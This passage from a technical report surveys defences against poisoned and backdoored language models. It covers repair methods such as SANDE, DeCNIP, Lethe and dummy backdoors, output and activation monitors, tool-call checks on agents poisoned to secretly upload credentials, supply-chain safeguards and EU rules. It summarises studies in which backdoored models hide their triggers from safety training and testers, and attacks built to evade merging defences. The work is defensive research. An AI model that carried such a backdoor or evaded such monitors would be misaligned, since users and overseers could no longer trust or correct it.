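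A checkpoint from the middle of the suspect run is a poor substitute for one saved before it. Training normally shuffles the examples, so if a dataset contains 250 poisoned ones, the model has trained on about 50 of them by a fifth of the way through the first pass. That can be enough to create a simple backdoor. Reverting to an earlier checkpoint also fails if the base model is poisoned, and a user who downloaded only a finished checkpoint may not have an earlier one.

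### Why ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place

Gradient-ascent unlearning needs a list of suspect examples, but anyone with the weights can train a model further on clean data without one. This can fail because the clean examples do not contain the trigger, which is also why extra clean data does little to weaken a backdoor during the original fine-tune.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models with backdoors that made them misbehave when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year, then gave them the usual safety training. The backdoors survived both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid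 the backdoor from testers.

Later experiments showed the same weakness in smaller models. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models of 4 and 7 billion parameters insult the user when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Further training on 10,000 clean examples left the attack success rate between 95% and 99.9%. Training on people's preferences between answers left it at 99.8% or higher.

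Training on clean data removes some backdoors. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters. Clean training cut the attack's success rate to 9% or less when the attacker had edited or poisoned particular layers of the model, but the rate stayed at 100% when the trigger was a pair of ordinary words that had to appear together. A defender who does not know how the attacker planted the backdoor cannot predict which result to expect.

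Since *Sleeper Agents*, researchers have developed repairs aimed at the backdoor itself. A defender who knows the trigger can easily repair the model by training it to give normal answers when the trigger is present. In tests by Li, Chen and colleagues, this reduced the attack's success rate to 0.02% or less.

If the defender knows only the unwanted output, their method, SANDE, creates a substitute for the trigger:

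1. Freeze the model and put a short sequence of adjustable numbers in front of ordinary prompts.
2. Train those numbers until they make the model produce the unwanted output.
3. Freeze the numbers and train the model to answer normally despite them.

After SANDE was applied, the attack succeeded at most 0.34% of the time. SANDE also worked when the researchers used only the first token of the insult. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points with the full insult and by 2.1 to 4.5 points with one token.

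### Pruning suspect neurons

Pruning removes or weakens parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. Older methods remove neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because some of them may be active only when the trigger appears. But a large language model may need many of those neurons for rare, legitimate requests.

DeCNIP, which Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, selects neurons more narrowly. It deals with backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. The researchers found that a trigger makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request look more like that of a harmless one. DeCNIP uses this as follows:

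1. Search for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as if they were harmless.
2. Record each neuron's average activation on harmless requests, on harmful requests, and on harmful requests with the string.
3. Select the neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign when the string is present.
4. Multiply the weights of those neurons by a small number, which weakens them without deleting them.

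DeCNIP's search resembles GCG, which did not recover planted triggers in the ToxScreen tests. The strings DeCNIP found also looked nothing like the real triggers, but they worked about as well. Weakening the neurons they activated mostly disabled the real triggers too. Across five models and four attacks, the real triggers' average success rate fell from 65% to 2.5%. The weakest result was on Llama-2, where 10% of attacks still succeeded. A general pruning method left the average at 30%.

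DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons and preserved about 97% of the models' scores on tests of conversation, coding and following instructions. It needed 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. The paper gives no running time, but the search requires many gradient calculations and probably takes most of the computing time.

Two of DeCNIP's settings would be hard to choose in practice. The method keeps a string only if its success rate reaches 90% of the original trigger's, which a real defender does not know. The paper also gives the multiplier in step 4 as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, and its tests show that too small a value severely damages the model. A defender would have to try several values and measure how much ability the model loses with each.

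### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture. Suppose fine-tuning changed the suspect's base weights in two ways, one for the task and one for the backdoor, and a clean model from the same base learned only the task. Then

suspect = base + task change + backdoor change

clean = base + task change

average of the two = base + task change + ½ × backdoor change

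The calculation shows how averaging can weaken a backdoor while preserving task performance, although the changes in a real model do not separate this neatly. Halving the backdoor change may also leave it too weak to override the model's normal answer.

Lethe, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2025, is designed for customers who hired someone else to fine-tune a model but still have the base model and the training data. The customer trains a small LoRA adapter on a clean tenth of that data. Lethe adds the adapter to the base model and merges the result with the suspect model along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It also adds dictionary definitions of the main words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

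Most of the benefit comes from merging. In a Llama-2 model that labels emotions, merging alone cut the two-word trigger's success rate from 100% to 13%. Definitions alone cut it only to 98%, and the two together cut it to 3%. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93%.

Across all the attacks on Llama-2, success rates fell from between 29% and 100% to between 0% and 8%, and scores on clean inputs never fell by more than 1.2 percentage points. Results on a DeepSeek model were more mixed. One chat backdoor still worked 16% of the time, and in another test the share of good answers to ordinary requests fell from 93% to 79%.

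An attacker who expects a merge can subtract a clean model's changes from the poisoned model before delivering it. After Lethe, the two-word trigger still worked 9% to 15% of the time with this adaptive attack, compared with 1% to 9% with the ordinary attack.

Training for Lethe took 19 to 34 minutes on one A100 graphics card, which would cost up to about $1.15 at $2 per GPU-hour. Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data took 153 to 227 minutes. Before merging, the customer should test the small clean model by itself. If it does the job well enough, there is no reason to mix the suspect model's weights into it.

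An older method called Fine-mixing merges the suspect model with its clean pretrained weights, then trains the merged model on clean data. In tests by Li, Chen and colleagues, it cut the attack's success rate from about 100% to zero on all four models, while MMLU scores fell by 1.1 to 3.3 points. Both methods need a clean base model, because merging two models that share a backdoor does not weaken it.

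### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, start from evidence that different triggers for the same behaviour work in similar ways inside a model. They measured how each trigger changed the model's activations and compared the directions of those changes. Even for different kinds of trigger, such as a made-up word and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle and later layers, where 1 means the same direction.

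The defender can therefore practise on a backdoor of their own:

1. Choose a dummy trigger, such as "BadMagic", and train the suspect to obey harmful requests that contain it. Include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model keeps its normal safeguards.
2. Train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger.

The second step weakens the defender's backdoor, and also the attacker's if the two share enough of their mechanism. The first step used 400 examples and the second used 200. Together they took less than nine minutes on one workstation GPU, which would cost under 30 cents at $2 per GPU-hour.

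On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the dummy method reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate from 55–93% to 0–7%. Training on ordinary refusals was much less reliable. For the writing-style trigger on Llama, it lowered the rate from 93% to 88%, while the dummy method lowered it to 7%.

The method raised Llama's scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, by 3% to 4% but lowered Mistral's by 10% to 13%. It also worked against a backdoor that made models give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Llama's accuracy with the unknown trigger rose from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% it reached without a trigger.

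However, the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. When Iwahana and colleagues planted and removed a dummy backdoor that produced insults, an unknown backdoor for harmful requests still worked 48% to 84% of the time. They suggest using several dummy backdoors for different behaviours, though this could take more resources and do more damage to the model. They did not test an attacker who tries to make the hidden backdoor work differently from the dummy.

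This table compares the repairs. The studies used different attacks and tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Repair | What the defender needs | Computing time | Attack success before and after | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further clean training | 10,000 clean examples | Not reported | About 100% to 95–99.9% | MMLU up 0.3 to 1.1 points in three of four models, down 0.4 in the other |
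| DeCNIP | 50 harmful and 100 ordinary requests | Not reported | 65% to 2.5% on average | About 3% lower |
| Lethe, on Llama-2 | Clean base model, a tenth of the training data | 19–34 minutes | 29–100% to 0–8% | At most 1.2 points lower |
| Dummy backdoor | Knowledge of the behaviour, 600 examples | 7–8.5 minutes | 55–93% to 0–7% | MT-Bench between 13% lower and 4% higher |

Like unlearning, these repairs are most useful to someone who cannot repeat the fine-tune on cleaned data.

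### What a lower attack success rate proves

To measure an attack success rate, a tester has to supply the trigger and recognise the planted behaviour. The researchers in all these studies could do both because they had planted the backdoors themselves. A defender who doesn't know the backdoor can measure the rate only for triggers and behaviours they have thought of.

In the failed test with insults, the repair cut the dummy backdoor's success rate on the Llama model from 100% to 1%, but the other backdoor still worked 62% of the time. A tester who knew only about the insults would have called the model clean.

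Even for a known trigger, the result has a margin of error. Iwahana and colleagues used 99 harmful requests, so a measured attack success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. They also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which may misclassify some answers.

General benchmarks can miss a backdoor because they average over ordinary requests, where a backdoored model behaves normally. Pallakonda and colleagues compared agents poisoned to secretly upload credentials with agents trained on the same conversations without the poison. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter agent scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. On another safety test, poisoned agents did better than clean ones.

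The tester can sometimes expose the bad behaviour without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, and gave their agents ordinary requests. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of requests, while the clean agents never did so in 12,000 trials across all settings. The tester still needs a way to recognise the bad call, and the researchers did not try this method on repaired models.

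A report on a repaired model should therefore list the triggers and behaviours tested, the number of prompts used and how often the attack still succeeded. Readers can check a specific claim such as "We found no unsafe code in 1,000 requests that mentioned the year 2024", but not a general one such as "The model is clean".

### Checking outputs and activations

A customer of a hosted service cannot change the model's weights, and a firm that can change them may still need protection while it investigates. Either can have a second model check every answer before it reaches the user. The second model can catch a cheerful summary of a disaster by comparing it with the source article. It is less likely to detect a slight preference for one company, because each answer may look reasonable on its own.

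CleanGen makes the comparison while the suspect is writing. For each token it calculates

suspicion = probability from the suspect / probability from a trusted reference model

If the suspect model gives a token a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 0.1%, the suspicion score is the ratio of the two, 900. When the score is above 20, the limit Chen and colleagues set, CleanGen uses the reference model's token instead. In their chat tests, this cut one backdoor's success rate from 75% to 11% on DeepSeek but only from 65% to 52% on GPT2-XL. In the DeCNIP tests by Li, Han and colleagues, the average attack success rate with CleanGen was still 38%.

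CleanGen needs a reference model that can handle the same task as the suspect model. Otherwise, it may replace specialist words that the suspect model learned legitimately. CleanGen also requires control over each output token, which hosted services seldom give their customers.

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported success with probes on models that the company had deliberately backdoored. Probes add negligible computation, since a linear probe on a layer with 4,096 activations needs 4,096 multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion to produce one token. But the operator needs access to the activations, and a probe that works on a laboratory backdoor may not work on an attacker's.

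### Restricting what the model receives

A firm can also make the trigger less likely to reach the model. For example, it can restrict an insurance claim summariser to claim documents in a fixed format, with no free-form instructions from users. If the task does not depend on the date, the firm can omit the date, which would block the trigger that Pallakonda and colleagues used unless the date appeared elsewhere in the input.

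The firm can also have a trusted model paraphrase each request. This may remove a trigger that depends on a strange word or an unusual style, but seldom one that depends on the request's topic. None of these restrictions stops poisoning that works without a trigger.

### Limits on an agent's tool calls

Agents need separate checks because they can do harm without writing anything suspicious to the user. In the tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, the agent's replies never mentioned the upload at normal settings, and at least 95% of the malicious calls came alongside the call that the user wanted. The researchers therefore check each call before it runs:

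1. A classifier with 66 million parameters reads the call and rates it safe, a warning or critical. This takes about 4 milliseconds.
2. If the rating is critical, a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

In a test on 10,007 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding a 2-billion-parameter judge reduced the false-positive rate to 1.73%, with an average delay of 520 milliseconds per call. GPT-5-nano reduced it to 0.67% but raised the delay to almost two seconds.

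The delay should be shorter in ordinary use. Almost a third of the test calls were malicious, and all of those went to the judge. If nearly every call is legitimate, only about 16% will go to the judge, and the average delay with the smaller judge will fall to about 0.2 seconds.

False alarms matter more for long tasks. If an agent makes 50 legitimate calls and the errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.73% gives a 58% chance that at least one call is wrongly blocked. At 0.67%, the chance is 29%. The agent's owner needs a quick way to review blocked calls, or users will soon switch off the check.

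The perfect detection rate is also weak evidence about other attacks, because every malicious call contained the same upload command. Fixed permissions do not depend on recognising an attack. An agent cannot upload credentials to an attacker's storage if it can send data only to approved addresses, and it cannot leak credentials it never receives. It can still misuse the permissions it needs for its work, for example by deleting files in a folder it has to edit.

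### Running costs and the cost of repair

The estimates below use $2 per GPU-hour and the November 2026 prices for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Sol. They assume a 300-token request and a 300-token answer, with 200 tokens of instructions for the judge and 100 for the paraphraser.

| Measure | One-off computing cost | Cost per query or call |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor | Less than $0.30 | None |
| Lethe | Up to $1.15 | A few extra tokens for definitions |
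| CleanGen | About $3.60 to train a reference model | 9–22% more time than one fine-tuned model, plus memory for a second model |
| Second model reads each answer | None | $0.00009 with Luna, $0.0017 with Sol |
| Paraphrasing each request | None | $0.0002 with Luna, $0.004 with Sol |
| Tool-call check with the 2-billion-parameter judge | Training a small classifier | About 0.2 seconds in ordinary use, 0.5 in the test |

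Checking answers with Luna costs as much as a Lethe repair after about 13,000 queries. A service with a million queries would pay about $85 a month with Luna and $1,700 with Sol, if those queries arrive over a month. For a small internal tool, checking every answer may cost less than the staff time needed to prepare clean data and test a repaired model. A busy service could repair the model first and then check only the answers or tool calls that could do serious harm.

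## Who in the supply chain can check most cheaply, and what do the rules require?

Poisoned data or a poisoned model has usually passed through several other organisations before a defender has to screen or repair it. Someone collected the data, a website hosted it, a developer trained a model on it, and a provider may have fine-tuned that model for a customer. Some of them could have stopped the poison for much less money, either because they can see things the final user cannot or because one check would have protected everyone further down the supply chain.

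### From collector to user

| Who | What they can see | Their cheapest checks | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Each item, its source and its date | Recording sources, hashing items, limiting each contributor | What a model will learn from the data |
| Host | Uploaded datasets and model files | Scanning each file once for all users | The training data behind a model |
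| Developer | Training data, weights and checkpoints | Influence scores, a checkpoint before each new dataset | The origin of data they bought, unless the seller recorded it |
| Fine-tuning provider | The customer's data, the base model and the tuned model | Comparing the two models, scoring the customer's examples | Which answers the customer would consider odd |
| Final user | Real requests and answers | Testing the tasks they actually use | The data, and often the weights |

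The collector has a particular advantage in checking datasets that consist of links. Many large image datasets list web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different content at the same address. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, calls this split-view poisoning and estimates that an attacker can often buy control of enough of a dataset to poison it for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. The attack is easy to detect if the collector recorded what each image looked like at the start, but a user who receives only the links has nothing to compare the images with.

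A host can save money overall by scanning a model once for everyone who downloads it. A backdoor scan of an 8-billion-parameter model costs less than $2, so if 10,000 people download the model, the host's scan replaces up to $20,000 worth of separate scans. But the host suffers little of the harm from a poisoned model and has to handle all the false alarms. If it scanned 100,000 models with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 clean models, and its staff would have to deal with the models' owners.

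### Source records and hashes

A source record lists where each example came from, who supplied it, when it arrived and who has edited it since. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping these records in a signed database that only allows additions. A small team can get much of the benefit from a table of suppliers and ordinary version-control software.

Records make repair much easier, though they do not block any attack. If one supplier turns out to be malicious, the team can delete everything from that supplier and re-run the fine-tune without working out which examples did the damage.

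A cryptographic hash protects data against later changes. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. It works as follows:

1. The collector calculates a hash for each item and publishes the list.
2. The collector signs the list with a private key, so that an attacker cannot replace both the data and the hashes.
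3. The user downloads the data, calculates the hashes again and discards any item that does not match.

Separate hashes for each example are more useful than one for the whole dataset, because they show which examples changed. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 52,000 examples take up 1.7 megabytes, and a laptop can calculate them in seconds.

Hashes stop split-view poisoning and tampering on a host's server or during a download, but not poison that was already in the data when the collector calculated them. If a contributor submits a cheerful summary of a deadly earthquake and the collector hashes it, the unaltered summary will pass every later hash check. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), supply-chain guidance from agencies in eight countries, includes the same warning. Signatures have a similar limit, because they show who approved the data but not whether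 that person was honest or careful.

### Limits on each contributor

A limit on how many examples one person can supply forces an attacker to use more accounts:

accounts needed = poisoned examples needed / examples allowed per account

If each account can contribute at most ten examples, an attacker who needs 250 has to control 25 accounts. The backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues planted needed at least 750 examples, so it would take at least 75 accounts.

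The limit on each contributor's examples should be a fixed number if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples. In a million-example dataset, a limit of 0.1% allows each contributor 1,000 examples, more than enough for a simple backdoor. A percentage works better against attacks that depend on the poisoned share of the data. If nobody can supply more than 1%, an attacker who wants 40% needs 40 accounts.

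Strict limits also require many honest contributors. A dataset of 52,000 examples with a limit of ten per contributor needs at least 5,200 people. With 200 contributors, the average contribution is 260 examples, so one person could plant all 250 poisoned examples without standing out. A firm that buys its data from three suppliers cannot use this defence, and has to choose its suppliers carefully and read a sample from each.

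For web data, NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might keep an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This also works for simple facts, but not for long answers to instructions, because two honest people will rarely write the same answer.

### Quarantine and saved checkpoints

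NCSC-NZ and its partners advise organisations to keep outside data on a separate, isolated system until automated tests have checked it for malware and poison. Isolation prevents a malicious file from reaching other computers, but the tests can catch only the kinds of poison that filters can detect. While the data is isolated, the team also has time to fine-tune one trial model with the new source and one without it, then compare them. For the 8-billion-parameter example, each trial costs about $3. A trial could reveal reversed summaries, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the team happens to use the trigger.

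Waiting also helps against an attack called frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker can edit a page just before the copy is made. Editors may soon correct the page, but the published copy keeps the false version. NSA and its partners cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest that Wikipedia copy pages in a random order or hold back edits until someone has reviewed them. A small team using the data can wait for the next copy and drop passages that appear only in the earlier one. This delays the team by two weeks, removes some legitimate text, and misses any edit that the editors never noticed.

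Saving a checkpoint before training on each new source gives the team a version to return to, though it does not stop any attack. If the team trains on its least trusted source last, it loses the least work by going back.

### What providers and hosts check now

Fine-tuning providers mostly look for harmful content. Microsoft screens a customer's training data on import and stops the job if the data contains too much hateful, violent or similar material. It tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job. Microsoft also tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the main current approaches as these two checks and moderation of the model's answers in use. It warns that a malicious dataset can look completely harmless, and that the resulting model may behave well in tests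 and misbehave only when someone uses the trigger.

These checks protect the provider against customers who want a harmful model. They do much less to protect a customer whose data somebody else has poisoned, because reversed news summaries or a preference for one company contain nothing hateful or violent. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) also reports that provider moderation has let poisoned data through.

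A customer may not learn much from a rejection either. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a training file as unsafe without explaining what triggered the rejection. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests even though an earlier model had passed with the same training data and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. These are individual complaints, but they show why a customer cannot treat a rejection as evidence of poison or a pass as evidence of clean data.

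The customer can check very small datasets with the least effort. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. At thirty seconds each, one person can read 100 examples in 50 minutes, and the customer knows better than the provider what a good answer looks like.

Hosts mainly check for malware, and they miss some of it. NCSC-NZ and its partners cite 2025 research in which malicious model files passed the security checks of popular sharing platforms. Users can reduce this risk by choosing file formats that store only weights and cannot run code. These formats do not protect against backdoors, because a backdoor is part of the weights.

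### Official advice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025, which it describes as voluntary guidance. To prevent poisoning, NIST (2025) recommends access controls, records of where data came from, filtering, and hashes that the supplier publishes and the downloader checks. But it warns that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult, and that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed triggers. It therefore also advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications that limit the damage from bad outputs.

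The guidance that NSA and its partners published in May 2025 is also advice, written mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" these organisations to review it. The agencies recommend hashes and signed records, and they also recommend that buyers ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This is a weak promise because a supplier who has never looked for poison can truthfully say they know of none. A certificate is more useful with the supplier's test results, which the agencies also suggest asking for.

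The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist. A small team can follow this advice for its fine-tuning data but hardly for its base model, since nearly every large language model has been trained on web data.

Some of the official advice fits poorly with the experiments described earlier:

- NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a hundred times more clean data barely weakened a simple backdoor.
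- They suggest that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack, while a gradual one points to ordinary changes in its inputs. A backdoor may cause neither until someone uses the trigger.
- NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend pruning and further fine-tuning to reduce the risk from poisoned models. Fine-tuning on clean data left some backdoors working more than 95% of the time.

The advice on records, hashes and quarantine holds up better, because it does not depend on recognising the poison.

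### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act creates a legal duty to guard against data poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The duty falls on the provider, the company that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name. Companies outside the EU are covered too if they supply systems there, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

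The duty was due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July:

- From December 2, 2027, it applies to systems for listed uses. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples.
- From August 2, 2028, it applies to high-risk systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

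The rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design does not change.

The article doesn't specify a method or detection rate. European standards bodies are drafting *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards), a cybersecurity standard that covers data and model poisoning and should make the duty more specific. Until it is ready, a provider has to decide what "appropriate" means and be prepared to defend that decision.

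The amended Article 25 may be more useful to a small firm. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The rule takes effect on the same dates as Article 15, and breaking it can lead to a fine. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model could use it to ask for test results or access to the base model. The rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models. It does not mention datasets, so a dataset supplier might argue that it does not apply to them.

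The Act also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. They can follow a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the law. According to ASIS International, the code's security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the chapter containing these measures, according to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute.

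| Text | Status | Whom it addresses or binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, March 2025 | Advice | Anyone who develops or uses machine learning |
| Joint data security guidance, May 2025 | Advice | Mainly organisations that use AI |
| Joint supply-chain guidance, March 2026 | Advice | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Duty from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU |
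| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Duty from the same dates | Those providers and their suppliers |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models |

A newspaper that fine-tunes a summariser for its own journalists would probably have no specific duty to check for poison under any of these texts.

### Should suppliers give auditors more access?

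The case for giving auditors more access is that it makes audits more accurate. Without token probabilities, the audit by Sun and colleagues found far fewer poisoned tasks and wrongly flagged most clean models, unless the auditor already knew which task to examine. The provider already has these probabilities, but customers have no easy way to get them.

Suppliers can object that such access exposes trade secrets. NIST lists model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to learn about a model's design or weights, among the risks of offering a model through an interface. Token probabilities reveal more than text, but that audit needs only the top five at each position, for at most about 270,000 positions. A provider could set a quota of that size for each tuned model, or limit access to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Nobody has shown how much the access allowed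 under such a quota would help someone trying to copy a model.

Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing the training data itself, which may contain personal or confidential material. A summary avoids most of this problem but is much less useful for finding poison. A customer cannot find 250 poisoned documents from a statement that 60% of a corpus came from websites and 10% from books. A list of suppliers with the number of examples from each would help more, because a customer who learns that one supplier was compromised could then check whether a model was trained on that supplier's data.

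The privacy objection hardly applies to a customer's own fine-tuning data. The provider could calculate an influence or gradient score for each example and list the most suspicious ones without revealing the weights or anyone else's data. With a method as fast as GradSentry, scoring 52,000 examples would cost at most about $1.50 in compute, though building and supporting the service would cost the provider far more.

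An attacker could use the same service to test different versions of a poisoned dataset and keep the one with the lowest scores. Providers could make this harder by limiting repeated submissions and returning a ranking instead of exact scores, though a patient attacker with several accounts might still succeed.

Keeping an old base model available is expensive if few customers use it. The provider could instead give customers a few weeks' notice before retiring it and let them save the model's answers and probabilities for later audits. NCSC-NZ and its partners advise buyers to write audit rights into their contracts, and a provider is more likely to grant a small customer this narrow right than a general right to inspect the model.

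## How should a limited budget be divided between checking data and checking models?

The computing for most of the checks described so far costs less than an hour of a reviewer's time, so a defender who can see both the data and the model can usually afford one check of each. The harder decision is how to use staff hours, which depends on how often the defender trains models, how much of the data is new, and whether the two checks are likely to miss the same attacks.

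### What each cost grows with

| Measure | Cost grows with | Computing cost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Training examples | $0.06 per 1,000 with Luna | 30 seconds per flagged example |
| Backdoor scan | Models | Less than $2 each | Minutes to read the strings, hours after an alarm |
| Query audit of 141 tasks | Models | $0.60 each at Luna prices | Preparing tasks, reading flagged strings |
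| Second model reads answers | Queries | $0.09 per 1,000 with Luna | Reviewing blocked answers |
| Re-running the fine-tune | Incidents | $3 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 52,000 examples | Finding the poison, testing the new model |

At these prices, $2 pays for running one backdoor scan, judging about 36,000 training examples, or checking about 24,000 answers. A firm that trains one model a year on millions of examples will spend more on screening data than on scans. The reverse is true for a firm that tries out a hundred downloaded models.

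A firm that adds data every month has to screen only the new examples, provided it screened the old ones properly. But it has to audit every new model from scratch, because each round of training changes the weights.

Checks on a model in use can become the largest cost. *ConfGuard* (2025) timed several of these checks on a Llama model that took 5.4 seconds per query without a defence. CleanGen raised this to 13.1 seconds, an increase of about 143%, compared with 9–22% in the tests described earlier. If the server handles one query at a time, the extra 7.7 seconds add up to about 2,140 GPU-hours over a million queries, or $4,300 at $2 per hour. ConfGuard's own method, which monitors the model's confidence as it generates text, added almost no delay.

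### The case for checking data first

In *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues prioritize checks done before training because they cost the least. A defender can check a model for poisoning only after paying to train it.

How much money a defender can save by checking data before training depends on the price of the training run. If there is a 5% chance that a dataset is poisoned, the expected loss from training on it unchecked is 15 cents for a $3 fine-tune and $1,700 for a $34,000 one. For a small fine-tune, a better reason to check the data is that it can show the defender which examples or supplier to remove, while a model audit may show only that something is wrong.

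Researchers have paid less attention to defences that work before training. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, mostly for image models. Nearly 60% of the defences worked on finished models, while fewer than 5% worked before training or combined several stages. Abad and colleagues argue that this focus on finished models neglects stages where an attack could be stopped more effectively.

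Their own experiments give the argument mixed support. On ImageNet-1K, a large image dataset, only one defence, which picks out clean data before training, both stopped the attacks and kept the models accurate. On a smaller dataset, the same defence reduced accuracy to single digits against a subtle attack that used correctly labelled images.

### The case for checking the model

A model check needs no training data and can catch poison introduced at any stage, including the pretraining of a base model built by someone else. Thota and Nilizadeh prefer to test the finished summariser when the defender has only a checkpoint. They describe searching large datasets for poisoned examples as costly and impractical.

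Model checks can also catch attacks that filters miss. After their filters failed against Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues concluded that defenders cannot rely on data checks to stop sophisticated attacks, and recommended auditing the trained model as well. Their advice was a clear change of emphasis from *Insider Training*, which they had published a few months earlier.

### Choosing one or combining them

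Thota and Nilizadeh tell defenders to choose a defence based on their access, and "not apply both sequentially". However, they also describe the two defences as complementary, and their results suggest a reason to use both. Spreading the poison across levels of influence weakened the data check, but the sensitivity test still detected the poisoned models.

The advice makes sense for the two defenders it is meant for, one with a suspect dataset and the other with only a checkpoint. It makes less sense for a firm that fine-tunes its own model, because that firm has the data before training and the model afterwards. The sensitivity test costs such a firm about 20 cents per model at Luna prices, plus a larger one-off cost to obtain clean models for calibration.

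Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from, checks on the dataset as a whole, and audits after training. This is the better advice for anyone with enough access, but their experiments show its limits. The triggered version of their attack survived the best-informed filter, and direct questions then flagged three of the four models no more than a fifth of the time. A firm that had used both checks would probably have released any of those three models.

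### When both checks miss the same attack

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work on security and law, complains of layered defences that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the checks fail independently, the calculation is simple:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of attacks that each check misses. A data filter's miss rate has to be measured per attack, not per example, because the few poisoned examples that get past the filter may be enough to plant the behaviour.

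Suppose each check misses 30 of every 100 attacks. If they fail independently, only 9 get past both. But some attacks may defeat both checks for the same reason, for example because the poison looks harmless in the data and the behaviour appears only under a narrow condition. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula for such cases:

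joint miss rate = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂

Here c is the share of attacks that defeat both checks for a common reason, and m₁ and m₂ are now the miss rates for the remaining attacks. If 20 of the 100 attacks defeat both checks, and each check also misses 10 of the other 80, each still misses 30 in total. The joint miss rate is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 × 0.125 ≈ 21%

This is more than twice the 9% that the simple formula predicts. A third check with the same weakness would lower it only to about 20%, compared with 2.7% if all three checks were independent.

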